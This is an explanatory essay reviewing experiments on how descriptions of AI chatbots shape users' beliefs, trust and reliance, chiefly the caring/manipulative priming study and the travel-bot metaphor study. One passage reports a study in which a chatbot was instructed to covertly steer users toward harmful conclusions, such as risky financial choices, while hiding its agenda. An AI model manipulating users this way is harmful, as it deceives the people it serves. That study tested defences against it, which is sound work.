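# How descriptions of an AI system change what people believe about it, and the effect on trust and reliance

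## What mental models, trust and reliance are, and how experiments vary belief

Most people who use an AI system know little about how it works. Some of what they believe about it comes from other people's descriptions, such as a product page, a news story or a line of introduction above a chat window. To study the influence of these descriptions, researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction run experiments in which they describe the same system differently to different people, which they call framing, and look at what changes. For instance, in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), people talked to the same chatbot after being told either that it was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives.

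A description might change what a person believes about a system, how the person rates it, or what the person does with its answers. It can change some of these without changing the others. For example, someone may decide that a chatbot means well and rate it highly on a questionnaire, but then ignore its advice.

### Mental models

A mental model is a person's idea of what a system is, how it works and what it will do. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks that a computer remembers typed text once someone presses "save". This model leaves out nearly everything about files and disks, but the novice can use it to predict correctly that switching the machine off before saving will lose the work.

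Researchers separate functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. Someone with only a functional model of a computer can write letters on it but may not know what to do when it fails to switch on. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tried to teach people a structural model. They gave 62 people an internet radio station that adapted to their taste in music. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and half had another 15 minutes on how the program decided that two artists were similar.

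Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so the researchers inferred it from a test. In each of six questions, participants chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles. The researchers weighted each answer by the participant's confidence, so scores ran from −24, for someone completely sure and always wrong, to +24. The group with the extra lesson scored higher. Other researchers interview people or question them while they work. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), instructions, explanations and experience all shape the user's mental model, which then shapes both trust and reliance. Most framing experiments assume some version of this sequence, but any step can fail to lead to the next.

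Functional and structural mental models cover a system's operation and mechanism. People also form beliefs about an AI's motives, such as whether it wants to help them, sell them something, or wants nothing at all. If they think it has a mind, they form beliefs about whether it understands, whether it feels, and what its character is. People use these beliefs to predict what the AI will do, even though the beliefs don't explain how it works. A shopper who thinks a chatbot wants to sell something will expect slanted recommendations. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) sorts metaphors for an AI, such as "toddler" or "shrewd executive", by warmth and competence. According to one psychological theory, people judge each other mainly on these two dimensions. Many of the experiments vary social beliefs like these without changing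 what users understand about the mechanism.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is acting on the system's output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, take this distinction from a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See. They argue that researchers should measure trust by asking people about it, because attitudes are subjective, and reliance by observing what people do, because it is behaviour. A common trust questionnaire has 12 items, whose scores researchers average or add up. More recently, McGrath and colleagues validated it for current AI applications and developed a three-item short form, as the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports.

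Much of the literature has used "trust" to mean both trust and reliance. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 on whether explaining an algorithm makes people trust it. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and "trust" meant the percentage of cases in which they went along with the algorithm. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and "trust" meant a survey score. Trust rose with some kinds of explanation in the hotel experiment but did not change in the admissions experiment. Both results may well be right, since the two teams measured different things.

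People can trust one system more than another without relying on it more. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and others, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment also matter. For example, a traveller with a train to catch might use a translation app that she does not trust.

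Some studies ask people how willing they would be to rely on a system in future. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) calls this "intended reliance". Because it is measured by questionnaire, it belongs with the ratings rather than with measures of behaviour.

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. But people sometimes agree with an AI because they already had the same answer in mind. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the AI's, then allow a change. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a sequence of this kind. Researchers can then measure switching, which is how often people who first disagreed with the AI changed to its answer. They exclude cases of initial agreement because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points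 out, nobody can infer reliance from them. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have committed themselves to one may cling to it.

Weight of advice is a finer measure for numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the whole distance between the two. If I guess that a house costs $200,000, the AI advises $300,000 and I settle on $250,000, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1.

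### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To judge whether following the AI was a good idea, researchers have to know which of its answers were right, and none of these measures includes that. Over-reliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

Suppose that an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. Two people see its answers, and each accepts 80 of them.

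| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Final answers correct | 84 | 68 |

The last row follows because each question has two options, so rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. User A keeps 72 right answers and corrects 12 wrong ones, improving on the AI's own score of 80. User B keeps 64 and corrects only 4, and would have done better to accept everything. User B accepts four in five of the AI's answers whether they are right or wrong, as one would expect from someone choosing at random which to accept. An experimenter who recorded only agreement would report no difference between the two users.

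The example follows one by Schoeffer and colleagues, who show that when an AI is right 7 times in 10 and a person accepts 7 of its 10 answers, the person's final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. Framing experiments usually measure a change in acceptance, which can also raise or lower accuracy. If a glowing description led user A to accept ten more answers, the final score could be anything from 74 (if all ten were wrong) to 90 (if eight were right and two wrong). We therefore can't tell whether greater acceptance is good or bad without separating the right answers from the wrong ones.

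Papers define the terms differently. Schoeffer and colleagues themselves compare total acceptance with the AI's accuracy, and by that standard neither user over-relies. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts over-reliance only when people abandon a correct initial answer for the AI's wrong one. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Studies also measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance (13 versus 8 in Raees and Papangelis's review). A description that makes people warier can look like a pure improvement if researchers don't count the good advice people rejected.

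### The same-system experiment

In the basic design, researchers prepare two or more descriptions of the same system and randomly assign each participant to one. The description may be a priming statement (a sentence or two that participants read before using the system), a label, a metaphor or a video. A manipulation check tests whether participants took in or believed the description. Participants then use the system, and the researchers record their ratings, behaviour or both.

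In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants and gave them one that suggested ways to continue their text whenever they pressed Tab. Half watched a video on how to use it. The other half watched a longer video that also explained how it worked. A language model produces candidate sentences, and the program filters them before showing any. Everyone then had up to twenty minutes to write a job cover letter. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions to count how many faulty ones each person accepted.

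Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in experience, mood and general faith in technology, and every group uses the same system. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from what the researchers told them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns that a system's description can produce placebo effects and so bias the results of user tests. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the way researchers introduce an AI adviser may partly explain why some studies find that people use its advice and others find that they discount it.

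The design does not show which part of a description caused the effect. Rismani and colleagues' longer video ran for nearly nine minutes and the shorter one for four, so the two groups differed in viewing time as well as in what they learned.

The manipulation check has limits too. In the same experiment, the group with the longer video did better on three questions about the assistant's inner workings, as intended, but worse on a question about whether the assistant used AI at all. The researchers suspect that people misread a "not" in that question. More importantly, the check tests what people took in, and someone can remember being told that a chatbot cares about her without believing it. Some researchers therefore also ask people, after they use the AI, what motive it had. The answer is the perceived motive, as distinct from the assigned condition, which is the description the person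 was randomly given.

Only a comparison between randomly assigned conditions shows what the description caused. Grouping people by the motive they perceived and comparing their ratings doesn't show this, because those groups aren't randomly assigned. People who end up thinking that a chatbot cares may have been trusting to begin with, or may have had a nicer conversation.

Unlike users of a program with fixed answers, two participants who start with the same chatbot can read quite different replies. One of the researchers behind the caring-or-manipulative experiment told MIT News that a description changes how people behave towards the AI, and that the AI changes too because it responds to them. The description still caused the difference in ratings, but part of its effect may have come through the conversation, and a higher rating may accurately reflect a better conversation. Researchers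 who want to rule this out have to write the AI's answers in advance.

### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants answer as they think the experimenter wants. Same-system experiments are open to it because the description also hints at which answer the experimenter wants. If experimenters tell people that a chatbot is caring and ask them ten minutes later how caring it was, some will call it caring even if they privately disagree.

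Ratings are the measure most affected by participants guessing what the study expects, since they lose nothing by giving a generous answer. Behaviour is somewhat less affected, especially when participants lose money or do visibly worse by following bad advice, although some may still follow the AI just to be helpful. Researchers can also hide the purpose of the study or ask about qualities that the description never mentioned. A manipulation check does not solve the problem, because it shows only that participants noticed the description, which they must also do to take a hint from it.

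### Assimilation and contrast

A description that changes what people expect could raise or lower their ratings. Khadpe and colleagues set out two theories with opposite predictions. Under assimilation, people judge an experience as closer to what they expected than it was. Under contrast, they judge it by how far it exceeded or fell short of what they expected.

Suppose you would have given a film 6 out of 10 had you heard nothing about it, but a friend calls it the best film of the year and you go in expecting a 9. If you assimilate, you see some of the greatness you were promised and give it a 7, whereas if you contrast, you are disappointed and give it a 5. Had the friend called the film dreadful, assimilation would have lowered your rating and contrast would have raised it.

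An oversold AI system is like that film. Assimilation predicts that people will rate it higher than if it had been described modestly. Contrast predicts that they will rate it lower, because they judge each mistake against a raised expectation. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research supporting each prediction. In line with assimilation, people who read a positive review of an interactive system before using it rated it higher. In line with contrast, users of voice assistants such as Alexa found hidden jokes, overestimated what the assistant could do, and then reported disappointment.

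Both effects occur, and which one occurs may depend partly on how easily users notice a failure. When a travel bot books the wrong city, users can easily tell that it fell short of its description. But a layperson who gets subtly wrong medical advice from a chatbot won't see a gap between the description and the performance, so contrast can't occur.

The theories also differ in how easily a demand effect could explain the evidence for them. People who rate a system highly after hearing that it is excellent may have assimilated their judgment to the description, or they may have been polite. Politeness is a poor explanation if the same description leads them to rate the system lower than they otherwise would.

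## Telling people that a chatbot cares about them or is trying to manipulate them

A chatbot may seem caring partly because of its replies and partly because of what the user already believed about it. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes, 2023) examines how much that prior belief contributes. Pataranutaporn said in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that the idea came from placebos in medicine. A sugar pill can help a patient who believes in it, so perhaps a chatbot seems kinder to someone who believes it is kind.

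### The experiment

The researchers asked 310 people to try a mental-health support chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each conversation lasted 10 to 30 minutes. Beforehand, participants answered general questions about AI, such as whether they would trust an AI system with their life savings, and read one of three priming statements, chosen at random. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, one statement described the chatbot as an ordinary text-completion program with no motives. Another described it as trained to have empathy. The third warned that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service.

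One group of 160 participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The other 150 participants talked to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows hand-written rules and often turns the user's words back into a question. Within each of these two groups, everyone used the same chatbot, whichever statement they had read.

Afterwards, participants described their experience in their own words and said what motive they thought the chatbot had: caring, manipulative, none or something else. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "The agent is trustworthy" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also filled in two standard questionnaires, one about how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was and the other about how demanding the task was.

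### Ratings by assigned condition

These are some of the average ratings for GPT-3 in each assigned condition, from the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. The last column is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the statements had no effect.

| Rating of GPT-3 (1 to 7) | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | p |
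|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 0.0005 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 | 0.0004 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 0.016 |
| Effective in giving mental-health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 0.019 |
| Felt a personal connection | 4.00 | 3.04 | 3.08 | 0.024 |
| Seemed human | 3.98 | 3.22 | 3.31 | 0.079 |
| Generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 | 0.13 |
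| Often said things that did not make sense | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 0.57 |

A sentence or two of description therefore moved people's ratings of an identical chatbot toward what the description said (assimilation). The researchers ran 22 such comparisons on the GPT-3 groups, and about one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. Eleven did, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the ratings overlap in meaning and so aren't eleven separate findings. Under a strict correction that divides 0.05 by the number of tests, only the differences in trustworthiness and empathy remain significant.

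People who read the caring statement gave higher ratings than the no-motives group on nearly everything favourable. People who read the manipulative statement gave almost the same ratings as the no-motives group, including on the quality of the advice and their willingness to recommend the chatbot to a friend, but they rated its trustworthiness 0.78 points lower. The evidence for that drop is only moderate (p of about 0.04 in a test on those two groups alone), and the evidence for the 0.54-point gap in trustworthiness between the caring and no-motives groups is weaker (p of about 0.10). The experiment clearly shows a difference in trust only between the caring and manipulative groups.

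The statements changed how people judged the chatbot's character but had little effect on how they judged its sentences. All three groups found GPT-3 repetitive (ratings between 5.20 and 5.70) and said that it mostly made sense. Their conversations were also similar in length, averaging between 42 and 45 messages.

Responses varied far more between individuals than between groups. In the no-motives group, one person said they were "absolutely amazed by this AI", while another called it a "typical worthless attempt at a trend". The standard deviation of most ratings was close to 2 points on a 7-point scale, larger than any gap in the table.

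### The same statements with ELIZA

The effect on trust disappeared with ELIZA. Mean trustworthiness was 1.83 for people who read that the chatbot was caring, 1.88 for those who read that it had no motives and 2.02 for those who read that it was manipulative (p = 0.78). The groups also did not differ significantly on empathy, willingness to recommend or the quality of the advice.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that a description has more effect when the AI is more sophisticated. The data fit this conclusion, but the descriptions may instead have had little effect on ELIZA's ratings because ELIZA performed so badly. Its users gave it between 6.13 and 6.59 out of 7 for often saying things that made no sense, and less than 1.3 for the effectiveness of its advice. Ratings that low can hardly fall further, so the warning about manipulation could not have lowered them much. The caring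 statement could have raised them but didn't, presumably because nobody can go on believing that a program cares about them when it keeps failing to follow what they say. If so, a description's effect depends on whether the user notices the failures, and it might have just as little effect for a modern chatbot that was visibly broken. The experiment can't separate the effect of sophistication from that of competence, because GPT-3 and ELIZA differ in both.

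The two descriptions of ELIZA may have had different effects. On a 20-point scale of frustration, people who had read that ELIZA was caring averaged 14.44, against 11.43 for people who had read that it was manipulative. They also found the conversation more mentally demanding (9.00 against 5.62). We would expect this if people who had hoped for a sympathetic listener were the most annoyed by ELIZA. But these were two of 22 tests, and neither result was quite significant after the strict correction for multiple tests.

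### How many people believed what they read

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reported that 88% of people told the chatbot was caring believed the description they were given, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gave 24% for the manipulative description. The 44% and 24% figures can't both be right, and the supplementary tables are enough to show which is correct.

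Among people who read the manipulative statement, the share who chose "manipulative" as the chatbot's motive after the conversation could not have been 44% for either GPT-3 or ELIZA. Participants answered in whole numbers, so a group's average rating multiplied by its size must be almost exactly a whole number. Checking this across all the ratings gives the size of each group. Of the 160 GPT-3 users, 52 read the manipulative statement. A share of 44% would need 23 of them to choose "manipulative", but only 16 of all 160 users did, so the share was at most 31%. For ELIZA, 47 people read the statement and 17 of all 150 users chose "manipulative", so the share was at most 36%. The lower figure of 24%, or about 12 of the 52 GPT-3 users, fits the tables.

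The 88% applies only to GPT-3. Of the 150 ELIZA users, 54 had read the same description of their chatbot as caring, but only 15 of the 150 called it caring, so at most 28% of those 54 believed the description.

The caring statement greatly changed beliefs about GPT-3. If MIT's 79% figure also applies to GPT-3 users, at most about 12 of the 54 people in the no-motives group (22%) called the chatbot caring, compared with 88% of those who had read that it was. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the statement must have caused most of that difference in answers.

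The warning failed by comparison, and not just because people shrugged it off and decided that the chatbot had no motives. In all, 78 GPT-3 users called it caring. Up to about 48 of them had read the caring statement and up to about 12 the no-motives statement, which leaves at least 18 who had read that it was manipulative. So more of the people who read the warning ended up calling the chatbot caring than ended up calling it manipulative. Ruby Liu described the same result in The Tech's *Silicon Souls* (2023): many of these participants, asked about the motive at the end, said caring or none. (Scientific American's report that a majority in all three groups had the experience they were led to expect can't be squared with this.)

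Pataranutaporn suggested to Axios that so few people accepted the warning because people are biased towards seeing the good in things, or because they may want to judge an AI for themselves. Liu told MIT News that a warning may work less like a belief and more like an instruction to form one's own opinion. The statements may also have differed in how easily a conversation could refute them. Someone who expects a chatbot to care can find confirmation in every sympathetic phrase, while someone who expects it to be nice in order to sell a service has good reason to drop the suspicion if no sales pitch comes. If so, many participants rejected the warning because they found out it was false, not because they were naive.

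Whichever explanation is right, the experiment compares a description that most people accepted with one that most people rejected, so it can't show how people rate a chatbot when they are convinced it is manipulating them.

### Assigned condition and perceived motive

The main result of Pataranutaporn and colleagues is that people who perceived a caring motive in the chatbot also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The differences are very large, but mostly because the comparison groups people by the motive they perceived.

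We can compare the gaps by dividing each difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings (the square root of the mean of the two groups' variances). When people are grouped by assigned condition, average trust in GPT-3 differs by 5.13 − 3.81 = 1.32 points between "caring" and "manipulative". The standard deviations are 1.35 and 1.93, so the typical spread is 1.67 and the standardised gap is about 0.8. When people are grouped by the motive they perceived, the difference is 5.17 − 2.38 = 2.79 points and the spread is 1.37, so the standardised gap is about 2.0.

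| Trustworthiness | "Caring" | "Manipulative" | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, by assigned condition | 5.13 | 3.81 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3, by perceived motive | 5.17 | 2.38 | 2.0 |
| ELIZA, by assigned condition | 1.83 | 2.02 | −0.1 |
| ELIZA, by perceived motive | 3.13 | 1.35 | 1.2 |

If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 means a random person from the higher group gives a better rating than a random person from the lower group about 71% of the time. With a gap of 2.0, the figure is about 92%.

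In the ELIZA rows, the statements had no effect on trust, yet people who perceived ELIZA as caring trusted it far more than people who perceived it as manipulative. Something other than the statements must have produced that gap, and it probably also affected the GPT-3 results.

The most likely common cause is the conversation itself. Participants reported the chatbot's perceived motive after the chat, so how the chat went could have influenced their answers. Suppose someone asks about her insomnia, gets the same stock suggestion three times and becomes irritated. At the end, she describes the chatbot's motive as "manipulative" and gives it a low score for trustworthiness. The bad conversation caused both answers, and the statement she read at the start may not have affected either.

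The 16 GPT-3 users who perceived manipulation seem to have had worse conversations. They rated the chatbot 3.81 for often saying things that made no sense, compared with 2.40 among those who perceived it as caring. They were also more frustrated (8.63 vs. 4.76 on the 20-point scale) and felt less successful at the task (11.88 vs. 16.06). None of these three measures differed significantly by assigned condition, so the statements are unlikely to explain the differences.

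Besides people's dispositions, the order of the questions may have strengthened the link, since the supplement lists the question about motive before the ratings. Someone who has just written that a chatbot is malicious, and explained why, would look inconsistent if she then rated it as trustworthy.

Comparing people by the description they read understates the effect of believing that a chatbot is manipulative. About three quarters of the people who read the warning didn't believe it, and their ratings dilute the group's average. The effect of believing the warning could therefore be much larger than the effect of reading it, and may well be above 0.8. But we can't measure it by comparing people according to the motive they perceived, because those who believed the chatbot was manipulative are the people whose conversations went badly. Anyone who writes product descriptions needs the effect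 of reading anyway, since a company can't choose what its customers conclude from a description.

### The claimed feedback loop

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also report a feedback loop between the user and the AI. Someone who expects manipulation might write in a cold or suspicious tone. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so its replies turn colder, and the user takes this as proof. Someone who expects care would start the same loop in the other direction. Ed Finn told ASU News that mistrust in a conversation leads to deeper mistrust, and Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that when people think the AI is caring, "they become more positive toward it".

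To look for this, the researchers scored every message with two standard programs, VADER and TextBlob, which rate the sentiment of a text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). They then fitted a straight line to see whether sentiment rose or fell during the conversation. The table gives the slopes for GPT-3, multiplied by 1,000, with p-values in brackets.

| Perceived motive and speaker | VADER | TextBlob |
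|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, human | −2.23 (0.001) | −1.89 (0.0003) |
| Manipulative, AI | −1.82 (0.026) | −1.70 (0.001) |
| Caring, human | +0.03 (0.94) | −0.30 (0.35) |
| Caring, AI | +1.00 (0.060) | +0.70 (0.039) |

Among people who perceived manipulation, both programs detected a fall in sentiment on both sides of the conversation. Among people who perceived care, the human side stayed flat and the AI's side rose slightly, but the rise was significant with only one of the two programs. The tables therefore provide much stronger evidence for a downward spiral than for an upward one. People who saw the chatbot as caring may have been friendlier from the start, which the slopes don't measure, but they did not become more positive as they talked. Among people who perceived no motive, neither side showed a significant trend. With ELIZA, there was no significant trend among people who perceived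 care or among those who perceived manipulation.

Even the downward trend is less certain than its p-values suggest. They match a calculation that treats each message as a separate observation, but the roughly 400 human messages in the manipulative group came from only 16 people. Messages from one person resemble each other, so a couple of conversations that became negative could account for much of the slope. The trend is also weak. A message's position in the conversation explains about 3% of the variation in sentiment in the human messages, and less in the AI's.

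A larger problem is that the supplement reports slopes only by perceived motive. Axios described the trends as differences between people who had been *told* different things, which would mean the statement caused them. But slopes grouped by perceived motive have the same weakness as the ratings. If a conversation deteriorates for any reason, sentiment will fall on both sides and the user will be left with a low opinion of the chatbot's motives, so this pattern could appear with or without the loop.

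To show a loop, researchers would have to compare the slopes between the randomly assigned groups and check that the user's tone changes before the AI's does. They could use scripted replies to measure how much of the effect on ratings remains without a loop.

At least some effects of this kind occur without any conversation. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, people rated written answers from physicians and from ChatGPT, under labels that were sometimes false. They found the chatbot's answers more empathic than the physicians', whichever label they saw. They also found any answer more empathic when they believed a physician had written it, so the highest ratings went to chatbot answers under a physician's name. These labels changed beliefs about who wrote the answer, not about the writer's motives, but they show that a description can change how much empathy people see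 in the same words. The statements in the 2023 experiment may have worked in this way too, without a loop.

### Demand effects and what the experiment left out

Demand effects could account for some of these results, because participants could easily guess the purpose of the study. The researchers even asked them to rate whether "the motive statement influenced your perception". Among GPT-3 users, the average rating was 4.57 for those who had read the caring statement, 4.17 for the manipulative one and 3.61 for the no-motives one. These ratings are weak evidence that the statements influenced people, because people can't know what they would have thought had they read something else. But they show that participants had the statement in mind and were willing to connect it with their ratings of the chatbot.

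The two ratings that changed most reliably, empathy and trustworthiness, are also the closest to the wording of the statements. This could be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, but a real change of belief about a chatbot's character would produce the same pattern.

The rest of the data is harder to explain if people were simply obeying the experimenter. The ELIZA users read the same statements and answered the same questions, and those who read that ELIZA cared about them did not call it empathetic out of politeness. Roughly three quarters of the GPT-3 users who read the warning did not repeat it. People seem to contradict what they were told when their own experience is clear enough. GPT-3's replies were more ambiguous, so the statements could have swayed users who had no firm view. A demand effect may therefore explain part of the 0.8,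 but the study can't show how much.

The experiment also did not measure reliance, which matters more for judging the danger of misleading descriptions. Participants never had to decide whether to follow a piece of advice, and the researchers did not sort the advice into good and bad. The closest measures were participants' ratings of whether they would recommend the chatbot to a friend and whether it would be useful in daily life. MIT News suggested that flattering descriptions might lead users to trust a chatbot too much and follow incorrect advice. That may be true, but this experiment did not test it.

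The setting also limits the findings. Participants were reviewing a service on a friend's behalf, and while some brought up troubles of their own, others asked the chatbot what it could do. A person who turns to a chatbot in distress has more at stake, and might believe more firmly that it cares or notice sooner that it doesn't. Each participant also had only one session, so the study can't show whether the effect would last.

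Trust and perceived empathy rose together here, but they don't always. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, five days of friendly conversation with an AI led people to see more empathy in the technology than five days of journaling did (67.80 against 51.62), but trust in chatbots was the same in both groups.

### Later studies of motives and prior beliefs

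GPT-3 is several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a newer model. The effect could now be stronger or weaker. Newer chatbots are more fluent and make fewer visible mistakes, so if users reject a description mainly when they see the system fail, descriptions should influence them more now than in 2023. But most people in 2023 had little experience with language models. Regular users today have formed their own opinions, which a one-sentence description may not change.

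In the closest recent experiment, the chatbot really was manipulative. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers had instructed it to push each person towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda, for example by nudging someone with a question about money towards high-risk decisions. Half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the other half saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, their interface tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and they could click to see the phrase and the hidden aim it might serve.

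People with the ordinary window rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for those with the tags, a standardised gap of 0.84. On a 100-point scale of belief in the harmful conclusion, people with the ordinary window shifted 15.3 points towards it and those with the tags shifted 3.3. People with the tags were also less inclined to act on the advice, but that gap was smaller (0.52), and the researchers asked only what people intended to do.

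In the 2023 study, GPT-3 users who read a warning gave trust ratings about 0.4 standard deviations below those of the no-motives group, half the gap that Smith and colleagues found. The two studies used different questions and different chatbots, so the ratio means little in itself, but there are good reasons to expect the tags to work better. They were true, they kept appearing during the conversation, and they pointed to particular phrases that users could check. Users can check a general accusation made before the chat only against the chatbot's behaviour, which was not manipulative in the 2023 study.

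The rating of 5.02 means that, on average, people believed that a chatbot working against them meant well. Perceived motive is evidently a poor guide to what an AI is doing. Most people in 2023 rejected a false accusation of manipulation, but some of them may have done so only because they think well of chatbots generally, rather than because they judged that one well. Smith and colleagues did not try the tags on an honest chatbot, so we can't tell from their study whether users would have resisted false ones.

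Pataranutaporn and Maes, from the 2023 team, have since studied beliefs that people already hold rather than beliefs that an experimenter supplies. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each person then received made-up predictions about their future as an investor from three supposed sources: an AI, their zodiac sign and a personality test. Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each prediction seemed.

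Most participants found the predictions convincing. The estimated validity rating of a favourable AI prediction was 5.10 out of 7. Participants rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points lower than the AI's, and those from the personality test about the same. People who gave astrology a higher rating also tended to rate the AI higher, by 0.31 points for each extra point, after adjusting for attitudes, personality and several other traits. People who believed more in the paranormal or had a more favourable attitude to AI also tended to rate the AI's predictions as more valid. A person who scored 40 points higher on the paranormal belief scale, where scores ran from 15 to 95, would rate the AI's prediction about 0.8 points higher.

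Lee and colleagues interpret this as "rational superstition", meaning that people believe AI predictions through intuition and mental shortcuts more than through critical thought. The evidence for this is thin. Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe in astrology, so these results are correlations. They could arise because some people give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about, which would make them appear to believe in both AI and astrology. A more direct test of critical thinking was inconclusive. More analytic thinkers rated the AI's predictions slightly *more* valid, by 0.13 points for each point on the scale of thinking style, but the plausible range was −0.01 to 0.26.

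The researchers did randomly assign whether participants received good or bad predictions. People who were told they would do badly as investors rated the predictions 1.19 points less valid than people who were told they would do well. All of the predictions were equally baseless, so participants apparently judged them partly by how welcome they were. Similarly, in the 2023 study, people accepted a pleasant description of a chatbot and resisted an unpleasant one. The parallel is loose because the later study varied what the AI told people, not how the AI was described. Still, a preference for good news would explain why a company can persuade customers that its chatbot cares about them more easily than a critic can persuade them of the opposite.

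The outcome here was also a set of ratings. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, the master's thesis that grew out of this work, Eunhae Lee proposes a further experiment to test whether people who hear an AI's prediction about their investing then act in ways that make it come true.

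## Describing an AI as a toddler, an expert, a machine, a tool or a companion

People who read that a chatbot cared about them rated it as more caring. But describing an AI as more capable can make people like it less. Khadpe and colleagues found that people liked a travel-booking bot more when the researchers introduced it as a toddler than when they introduced it as a trained professional.

### A travel bot played by hidden humans

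The researchers hired five customer-support workers to play the bot over text chat, a method known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. Each participant planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, and had to choose a hotel and two flights. The workers looked up options in a database the researchers had built, replied in a neutral tone, and apologised when the database didn't contain an answer. They did not know which description each participant had read.

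Before chatting, participants read that the bot was "modeled after" one of four characters. Other people had already rated these characters for warmth and competence.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |
| Low warmth | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |

A fifth group read no description. Each group had about 28 people, who rated the bot from 1 to 5 before and after using it.

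| Average rating | Low-competence descriptions | High-competence descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, judged after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with the bot | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Before the chat, people expected less of an AI described as a toddler or a teenager, as intended. People who read no description had an expectation score of 2.99, almost as high as those who read that it was an expert. After the chat the order reversed, which fits the idea that people judged the AI by contrast with its description, but not the idea that they were being polite.

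Khadpe and colleagues explain the result by saying that people forgive the mistakes of a bot they expect little from, and are harder on a supposed expert. Their averages suggest a milder explanation. Even the people who expected an expert found the bot more usable than they had predicted (3.58 against 3.10). The others' ratings simply rose more, by 1.61 points. So the experiment compares a big pleasant surprise with a small one. It doesn't show how people react when an AI falls short of a glowing description, as an oversold product does.

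A second study, with 20 people per group, added characters between the toddler and the trained professional. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler differed significantly from any other character, though Khadpe and colleagues describe the scores as a steady decline. Contrast alone would predict the second-highest desire to cooperate for a "middle schooler", but that character scored only 3.52, compared with 4.50 for the toddler and 3.87 for the trained professional.

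Part of the effect may be specific to toddlers. The idea of a toddler booking flights is slightly funny, which could have put people in a good mood. Also, one of the two questions about cooperation asked how likely people would be to help the AI, and adults are used to helping toddlers. But I don't think this explains everything. In the first study, the benefit of a low-competence description did not depend significantly on warmth, so describing the AI as an inexperienced teenager probably helped too.

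### Why warmth worked differently

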